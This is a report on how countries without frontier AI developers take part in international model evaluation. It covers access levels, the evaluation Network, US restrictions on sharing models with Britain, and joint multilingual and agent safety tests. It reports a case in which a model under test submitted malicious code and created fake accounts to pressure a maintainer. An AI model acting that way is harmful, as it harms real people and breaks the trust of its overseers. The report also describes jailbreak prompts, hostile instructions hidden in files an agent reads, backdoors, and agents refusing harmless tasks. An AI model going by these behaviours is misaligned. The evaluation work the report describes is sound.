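# How countries without frontier AI development can take part in international AI safety evaluation and information exchange

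## Who builds frontier AI, who tests it, and what countries exchange

International AI safety evaluation is the testing of advanced AI models by governments, alone or together, to learn what harm the models could do. It focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies build them, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Nearly every other country uses such models without building any. A model that can break into a poorly defended company network can do so in Nairobi as well as in San Francisco, so a government with no frontier company still has reason to want the models tested and to be told when a test finds a problem.

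### Where frontier models come from

"Frontier" is a relative term, and the level of capability it refers to rises quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many standard tests into a single index. GPT-4, which led the field when OpenAI released it in March 2023, scores about 126. GPT-5 nano, a smaller version of the model OpenAI released in August 2025, scores about 140. A country whose best developer made no progress for two years would therefore no longer be at the frontier.

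By Epoch AI's measure, American developers produced every model at the frontier between 2023 and early 2026. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described the frontier in late November 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, by contrast, dozens of companies make competitive models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and the food-delivery firm Meituan. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines.

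Estimates of how far China trails the frontier depend on the measure. Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to fourteen. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). That July, it judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measures the lag in hacking skills alone and ranks Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. CAISI is hardly a neutral judge of Chinese models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

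The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), by contrast, reports that the difference between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. Both kinds of figure can be right, since a small difference in scores on a given day may still take months to make up. The lag is more useful for safety purposes because it indicates roughly how long after an American model appears to expect a comparable Chinese one, quite possibly in a form that anyone can download.

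A frontier state is a country whose own companies build frontier models, and every other country is a non-frontier state. We count China as a frontier state, although its models are some months behind the frontier, because excluding it would group it with countries much further behind.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI. They gave the model initial access to a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and told it to attack. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts and finished the attack once. The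 American models with the strongest cyber skills averaged 28.5 steps, and the two most reliable of them finished six and seven times out of ten.

The simulated network had no defenders, the testers had built in a way through, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. One success in ten therefore shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it is inside, but not that it could take over a better-defended one, such as a bank's.

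The result also depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate its ability. Testers can give a model better instructions, better tools or more tokens (the fragments of words in which it reads and writes). Here they allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They also ran the closed American models with their model safeguards switched off. Model safeguards make a model refuse harmful requests or block them, so testers who leave them on may record a refusal when they meant to measure a skill. Testing whether model safeguards work is a separate task, and Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

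The timing of a test determines what anyone can do with the result. Pre-deployment testing happens before a model's release, so a bad result can delay the release or lead the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards first. This testing requires the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to allow it. Once a model is on sale, a government can often test it as an ordinary customer, but by then the public has it too. The developer can still restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

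Kimi K3 fell between these cases. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which would make withdrawal impossible. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, too late for pre-deployment testing but before the planned release of the weights. The speed also made their testing less complete, as they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

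### Which countries have what

UK AISI and CAISI are both AI safety institutes, a label for any government-backed body that tests AI models or studies their risks, whatever its official name. The United States has one of the strongest institutes, but China, which also builds frontier models, does not. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. Several of its member organisations, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run evaluations, though Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good these were.

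Britain has a capable testing body but no home-owned frontier developer. It is the clearest example of this combination, and perhaps the only one. More countries have small testing bodies, including Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Singer and colleagues point out that the institutes in Canada, France and India are coalitions of existing organisations, not new agencies. Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a testing body. Kenya is close to this group because it has no dedicated institute, though it has joined the international network of institutes. The European Union doesn't fit these categories because it is not a country and its AI Office is a regulator as well as a testing body.

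Classing an institute as "capable" or "small" is a matter of judgement, based on whether it can run demanding tests on the newest models soon after they appear or has to choose a few things to look at. The French institute, INESIA, published advice in July 2026 for evaluators who are short of time, computing power, access or expertise. It recommends first identifying the decision the test is meant to inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where those find something.

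Countries in the same class can differ in wealth and industry. A middle power is a non-frontier state with notable wealth, technical skill or market size, or with a place in the chip supply chain. Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and the Netherlands are middle powers.

Four countries are hard to classify as frontier or non-frontier. The United Kingdom is the hardest because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI lists the company's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Ownership seems the better test for deciding whose government has the first claim on a developer's cooperation. By that test Britain is a non-frontier state, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, is American and has the final say over budgets and releases. There is still a fair case for calling Britain a frontier state, since many of the people who build Google's models live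 there, British law applies to them, and the British institute can recruit from the same pool.

The choice matters because much of the evidence that a country can test frontier models without building them comes from Britain. Anyone who thinks DeepMind's presence explains the British institute's success should discount that evidence somewhat, but probably not by much. Kimi K3 came from a Beijing company with no British parent or headquarters, and UK AISI tested it within a week of its release.

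France, Canada and South Korea have their own companies that train large models (Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, and LG, Naver and others in South Korea), but none of the three has a model at the frontier. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores about 135 on Epoch AI's index. The model DeepSeek released that January scores 139, and OpenAI's o3, already on sale by May, scores about 147. On this evidence all three countries are non-frontier states, though the figures are a year and a half old and a single strong release could change that. Unlike most non-frontier states, they have engineers who have trained large models, which is useful experience for a testing body.

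### The Network

Institutes from different countries work together mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members in July 2026 as the Network had at its start.

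The Network grew out of a summit in Seoul, where governments released a statement of intent on AI safety science on 21 May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry says the Network's work builds on that statement. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The Network was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the American institute was its founder.

During 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one dropped the word. When the members met in Vancouver that July, they discussed renaming the Network as well. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), which draws on an interview with the head of the South Korean institute, reports that some members objected and the proposal failed. The members renamed the Network five months later in San Diego,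 where the United Kingdom also became Network Coordinator. The UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The Network narrowed its programme when it changed its name. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on, including that evaluators should specify what a test is for before they run it and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out these points and five questions the members had not settled, such as how much of a sensitive test an evaluator should disclose. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document.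 The Network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, wrote it for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who are independent of the company that built the model (NAAIMES, 2026).

Agreeing on how to measure a model is easier than agreeing on how much risk to accept, and the narrower programme has probably helped keep ten governments with different views working together. It also means the Network offers little advice on what should happen after a worrying result. The Network publishes guidance and has no power to block a release.

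China is not a member of the Network, so the Network includes only one of the two frontier states. A Chinese application would face an obvious obstacle, because one of the American institute's aims in the Network is to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). India is not a member either, although it has an institute and the Network planned to meet at the summit India hosted in February 2026. No Latin American country belongs, and Kenya is the only African member. Germany and the Netherlands take part only through the European Union.

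### Three ways of taking part

For a government, taking part in AI safety cooperation can mean any of three activities. One is running tests, which requires skilled people, computing power and some form of access to the model. The UK largely does its own testing, and Network members have also run tests jointly.

Countries can also exchange information. A government can receive a warning about a dangerous model without having tested anything, if somebody trusts it with the warning and it has officials who can act on it. It can also supply information, such as a report that a model fails to refuse harmful requests in a local language. Some of this information is risky to share. In July 2026, answering one of the Network's open questions, the Canadian institute argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding details that could help someone build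 a weapon or get round model safeguards.

The third activity is helping to decide what evaluators test and what follows from the results. The Canadian, French and Singaporean institutes each wrote the Network's published answer to one of the five open questions, so non-frontier states clearly influence how evaluators work. In Vancouver, some members were also able to delay the name change, at least for a few months. Neither kind of influence comes close to a say in whether an American or Chinese company releases a model.

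A country may do one of these three things and not the others. India could host an AI summit without having a vote in the Network, and a government with no laboratory could still act on another country's warning. Which of the three, if any, require a country's own companies to build frontier models?

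## How a country gets access to models it did not build

Of these activities, running tests depends most on someone else's consent, because a tester first needs the model. A company can also choose how much access to grant. It can let a government question a finished product for three days, or supply an unfiltered version for a month along with the results of its own tests, and it may call both "access". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into three parts: how far into the model the tester can reach, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the tester has.

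### How far into the model a tester can reach

A tester with black-box access can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to give the model a task, such as the simulated network attack that Kimi K3 attempted, or to look for wordings that get around its refusals. How much the tester learns depends on which version of the model they test. For tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer can provide a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse, and turn off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. It can also show the tester the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. This helps the tester tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

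The main weakness of black-box testing is that testers cannot try every input, so a poor result may reflect poor elicitation. Black-box testing is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour when a particular input appears. The developer risks relatively little because the model's internal workings stay hidden, although a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to carry out a real attack.

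Grey-box access also lets the tester see or control part of the model's internal workings. The tester might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. Suppose a model would give a dangerous correct answer 2% of the time. A tester who samples 50 answers has about a 36% chance of seeing no correct one, and may conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. Log-probabilities would show the 2% directly, at least for short answers. They help less with a long task such as a network attack, which a model can complete in many different ways.

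Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the tester's own data. A model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still have learned the relevant facts, and a little extra training can get the model to state them. Testing a fine-tuned version therefore gives a better estimate of the model's maximum capabilities. This is particularly important for open-weight models and others that customers can fine-tune, because an attacker could fine-tune them too. Grey-box access also increases the developer's risk of leaks. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out hidden details of commercial models, such as their size, and a tester's notes on how to defeat the filters would be useful to criminals.

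With white-box access, a tester can inspect or modify everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it works) and its gradients (which show how a small change in any part would alter the output). The tester can search the activations for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, or alter them to bring out behaviour that no prompt has revealed. White-box access also carries the greatest risk for the developer, because a tester could use it to reconstruct parts of the model or even all of its weights.

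Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through a controlled interface, or invite them on site. Cryptographic and hardware methods may eventually allow deeper inspection with less exposure. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, raised a version of the on-site arrangement, telling a parliamentary committee that independent experts might work inside AI companies. Byrne (2026) published the transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

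The evidence for white-box testing comes from open models. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model, so how much it would add to evaluations of frontier models is still partly a guess.

Testing carries risks besides leaks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people outside the tests. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm and has since strengthened its test environment. But because this happened at one of the most experienced testing bodies in the world, a developer could reasonably ask a newer institute how it would prevent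 the same thing.

### Information and time

The developer can also give the tester information that questioning the model would not reliably reveal. A description of the training data indicates which dangerous subjects the model may have learned. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, can show whether the model failed to answer because it lacked the ability or because it was told not to. The developer's own test results let the tester check whether their findings disagree. OpenAI once assured METR, an independent evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Knowing how the filters work helps the tester look for gaps in them. Sharing any of this information risks helping competitors copy the developer's methods or helping attackers defeat its protections.

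Extra information does not make up for shallow access to the model. A tester who has the complete training data but can only send prompts will still find it very hard to detect a backdoor.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a British testing company, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a few days, a tester can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests or repeat those that failed. Longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so the version on sale differs from the one evaluators tested.

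These comparisons assume a fixed number of testers. A small institute would probably gain more from extra weeks than from deeper access, since five people with one week would have little time to use white-box tools.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three access levels. Each level includes what the levels above it in the table provide.

| Access level | Reach into the model | Information | Time |
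|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the option to turn filters off | Outline of training topics, system prompt, statements about internal tests, how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
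| AL3 | White-box, including activations, gradients and direct testing of the filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They also think frontier companies could readily provide AL2 today. But the levels are recommendations more than descriptions of the access evaluators currently get. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 tests, for example, did not meet the AL1 standard for time.

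### Public interfaces and open-weight models

The simplest way for a government to get access is to wait for a model's release and use it as any customer would. This requires no agreement, but the government gets only the public version, with its safeguards on. Limits on customer requests may also prevent it from running enough tests for a reliable result.

A government that relies on public interfaces can lose access if the developer closes its account or withdraws the model, or if the developer's home government cuts off foreign customers, as the US government did in June 2026. It also cannot test models that never go on general sale, which include some of the models it has most reason to worry about. Anthropic, for example, offers its Mythos models, which have the fewest restrictions on hacking and biology, only to selected partners.

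A tester with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without filters, fine-tune it and examine its activations for as long as necessary. This white-box access requires nobody's permission, and nobody can withdraw it. However, it does not include the private information in the third column of the table, and a developer can decide not to release the weights of its next model.

Open-weight models also give a rough idea of what closed models could do a few months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same hacking ability as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A country that tests only open-weight models will therefore miss the newest frontier capabilities, but fewer of them than it would have a year ago.

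### Voluntary agreements with developers

Since founding its institute in 2023, Britain has relied on voluntary agreements to test closed models before release. These agreements have given it some of the deepest publicly known access to such models. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, details of how they work and lists of known weaknesses. Google DeepMind has signed a research agreement with the British institute.

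In return for access, developers learn of faults their own staff missed, and a favourable result from a government body carries more weight with customers than the company's own assurance. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. An institute that finds nothing new has less to offer developers, which makes this route difficult for a newcomer.

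A developer can end a voluntary arrangement at any time. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and would need legislation to get it. The developer's home government can also ask the developer to end the arrangement.

### Law tied to market access

A government can instead make testing a condition of selling in its market. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which covers general-purpose models wherever their developer is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

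Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, through its AI Office. It can do so to judge compliance when a developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", wording broad enough to cover more than black-box access. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

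The Act's duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. As of late 2026, there is therefore little practice to judge its enforcement powers by.

The Code of Practice sets out in more detail how a developer can meet its duties under the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The Code requires signatories to give independent outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these three phrases to their access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. This is their interpretation, not the Commission's, and they acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. The outside evaluators do not have to be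 government bodies, so the Code could improve testing in general without giving any particular country's institute a role.

A developer cannot withdraw from the law as it could from a voluntary agreement, but it can keep a model out of Europe. The Commission's powers depend on the model being on the EU market, so they mostly take effect at release or afterwards. They probably don't cover a model that a company uses only internally or supplies only to American customers. The EU could also weaken the law or choose not to enforce it, and the American government could forbid a company to comply. The threat of losing market access gives the EU more leverage than it would give a small country whose market a developer could easily do without.

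### Access through a frontier state's institute

A country can also work through the frontier state's own testing body. In the United States, CAISI or another agency tests a model first, then shares the results with a partner, lets the partner join the test, or approves the partner's own access to the model. This route may need the fewest resources for a government with few testers, and American officials can often obtain access that a foreign institute could not.

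The frontier state controls this route and can delay a result, leave out parts it considers sensitive, or stop sharing altogether. The partner may be unable to tell what is missing. China offers no equivalent because it has no comparable state testing body, but this matters less because many Chinese models are open-weight. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together, neither needed the other's permission to use it.

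Britain now offers an indirect version of this arrangement. On 30 November, Burnham said he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A country that accepts could learn a lot about testing and might see some British results. But it would depend on the British government as well as on the developers and the US government, and events in autumn 2026 had just shown that Britain's own access could disappear quickly.

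### The American limits of June and July 2026

In June, the United States ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on Tuesday 9 June, selling Fable to the public and limiting Mythos to trusted partners, and it received the order that Friday evening. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models and reports that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign-born staff. Officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

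Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that such an order requires AI companies to consider how they would establish their users' nationality. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

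In July the administration took a more regular role in deciding who got access. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing which organisations could use their strongest cybersecurity models, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that their partner lists began to need government approval. The White House called the arrangement voluntary. Sources for CNBC, the American broadcaster that broke the story, disputed this.

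### The withholding of models from Britain

At the start of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones. UK AISI tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra that same week, so it had not lost access to American models in general.

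On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering these models too.

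A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies," and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The security argument has some merit. If a model can find serious flaws in software, the first government to use it can repair its own systems before others learn of the flaws. An unreleased model is also more likely to leak when more organizations hold it.

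The claim about a standing policy is harder to accept at face value. Leading developers had been giving Britain models before release for nearly three years, and UK AISI had tested Astra only three weeks earlier. The claim fits this record if American agencies had always gone first and the British had followed soon after. In that case, Washington departed from past practice in September by making Britain wait until after the release, which is a large change for a tester whose purpose is to find problems before release.

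Private lobbying was more effective than UK AISI's restrained public response. The Cabinet Office at first said only that the institute continued to "collaborate closely" with companies, including Anthropic. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (cited in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

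Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The restriction probably lasted longer, since Mythos 5.1 had come out about three weeks before the first report and nobody has said publicly when the White House made its request. Butcher describes an order that prompted Anthropic to hold the model back, while Stan describes a request with which Anthropic "appears to have agreed". A request seems more likely, since that matches both Politico's original story and the Reuters account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

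If so, the case shows more about voluntary access than an order would have. In June the government used its legal powers to compel Anthropic, but in September it seems to have needed only to ask. Neither Britain nor Anthropic had to break an agreement, because Anthropic had never been obliged to share the model. The request also pushed Britain, without its choosing, from dealing directly with developers towards waiting for a frontier state's agencies to finish their review.

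Britain regained voluntary access within weeks, apparently through ordinary diplomacy, so the case does not prove that such access is worthless. On 1 December, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports tests of both models with their safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer could not have run those tests, so OpenAI was again giving the institute more than public access. The tests do not show how much access Anthropic has restored, or whether Britain will see the next model before its release. The October reversal allowed companies to share models with Britain but did not require them to.

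Another country might not recover its access as quickly as Britain did. Britain is a close American ally, and developers value the tests run by its institute, which Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. If Washington made the same request about the institute in Kenya or South Korea, a company would have less reason to object and the White House would have less reason to reconsider.

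It is also unclear whether a law would have protected Britain. A British version of the EU's powers might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations. It might have helped with Claude Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models if they were on sale in Britain. A company with a legal duty in Britain has a good reason to refuse an informal request from the US government, but a British law could not free it to disobey a formal export order like the one in June.

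## How unequal institutes divide the work of a joint test

Institutes that test a model together can avoid most disputes over access by choosing an open-weight one. The Network has usually done this in its joint testing exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Members treated the exercises mainly as practice in testing methods, and none ended in a verdict on whether a model was fit for release. But the reports on them are the best record of how institutes with very different resources share the work, because they mostly name who chose the questions, who ran the models and who checked the answers.

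The Network seems not to have run a fourth joint exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found none published by October 2026, and UK AISI mentions none in its account of the Network's July 2026 meeting. Smaller groups have continued to test models together, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

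### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on the same public question sets. On a set of school maths problems, the American team got 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team, at first, 89.9%, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap to small differences in the limit on the length of the model's output and in how the software extracted the final answer from the text. The teams discovered this only after sharing their code and output logs. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

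On a reading test, the model's scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, where the team had put more work into the instructions. The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

These results are a good argument for letting one institute run the whole test, since a common set-up removes differences unrelated to the model. But Singapore's mistake was discovered because two other institutes had run the same test. If Singapore had worked alone, the report would probably have included the incorrect figure of 89.9%.

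### The multilingual exercise, step by step

In February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test of how well model safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow the work from one institute to the next.

The group first chose two open-weight models that were not at the frontier, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). The published results label them Model A and Model B without identifying which is which.

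The group then took 699 English prompts from three existing datasets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, for example by getting it to reveal a password. The rest covered privacy (148), intellectual property (100), violent crime (100) and non-violent crime (100). Some prompts were harmless, so a model could not do well by refusing everything.

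Members translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, using machines and people, and native speakers checked the results. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Canada, which handled Cantonese and Farsi, translated only part of the set, leaving out the jailbreaking prompts in both languages.

Singapore ran both models in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform. Japan and Australia separately ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether hosting the models elsewhere changed the results.

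A third AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Staff at each institute reviewed the responses in one to three languages, following a guide that Singapore had written. When they disagreed with the model, they noted why, and their verdict counted. Singapore analysed the combined results, and the institutes wrote the sections on their own languages.

Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand, running Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and on a test set of about 13,000 prompts from France. Japan and South Korea translated material for it. Members agreed on settings beforehand and read the logs in Inspect, a British open-source tool. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster than in the pilot.

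### What the multilingual exercise found

On average, people judged 85.1% of Model A's responses acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. The models scored slightly lower in most other languages than in English, including well-resourced ones such as Japanese and Mandarin, but never by more than about 10 to 15 points. On privacy, however, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

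Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time. In Japan's own runs, jailbreaking attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English.

The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The disagreements most often arose when a response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful advice, and the judge accepted the warning. The Japanese team noted that reviewers could see the judge's verdict while making their own. This probably led some of them to agree with it, so the true disagreement rate may be higher.

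Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili responses. The two models were up to 31 points apart in some categories. They mixed Kiswahili with English, sometimes repeated the question instead of answering it, and made up more than they did in English. In one case a model said it would not reveal a secret word but revealed it in the same response. The judge failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

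Local reviewers also caught problems with the questions. The Canadian reviewer of the Cantonese responses noticed that one prompt, meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright, concerned a T.S. Eliot poem that had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A literal translation would have repeated that mistake in every language.

Each language was tested only once, apart from some early consistency checks, and there were very few reviewers. One person assessed all the Farsi responses. However, Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote, not from reviewers' differing opinions. The general pattern is therefore believable, but a gap of two or three points between languages may mean nothing.

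### The exercise on AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a payment system to carry out a task in several steps. Nine members took part, all except the United States. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on cybersecurity.

For the first strand, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools they required. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others looked ordinary, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hostile instruction. In a third kind,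 the user had overlooked a risk, such as a password in one of a batch of tweets to be posted.

Singapore again ran the main tests, on a large closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B), and used two AI judges. It also corrected a flaw in the February procedure by keeping the judges' verdicts separate from the sheets human reviewers used. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English annotations. France tried simpler instructions for the judge on a model it hosted itself, and South Korea varied the size of the models and the randomness of their output.

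Model A passed 46% of tasks on average and Model B 23%. Their best results in any language were about 57% and 35%, compared with about 99% for the best category in February. Agents seem harder to make safe than chatbots, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because an agent had to be competent as well as cautious to pass. Agents often failed because they refused a harmless request or couldn't use their tools, so although Model B failed 77% of tasks, not all of its failures were harmful.

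In the Canadian team's Farsi tests, agents often started a harmful task and then failed to finish it, while in English they more often completed it. The team concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi, not more careful, and expects them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves. A test that recorded only completed harmful tasks would have made the agents look safer in Farsi than in English.

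In Kiswahili, Model A passed 50.6% of tasks and Model B 19.9%, compared with 57.1% and 24.4% in English. Model B refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests involving sensitive information. Kenyan reviewers found that Model A would share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

The judges did worse than in February. They disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and in up to 41% for one language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the judges supports only English, according to its developer, which probably contributed to the disagreement.

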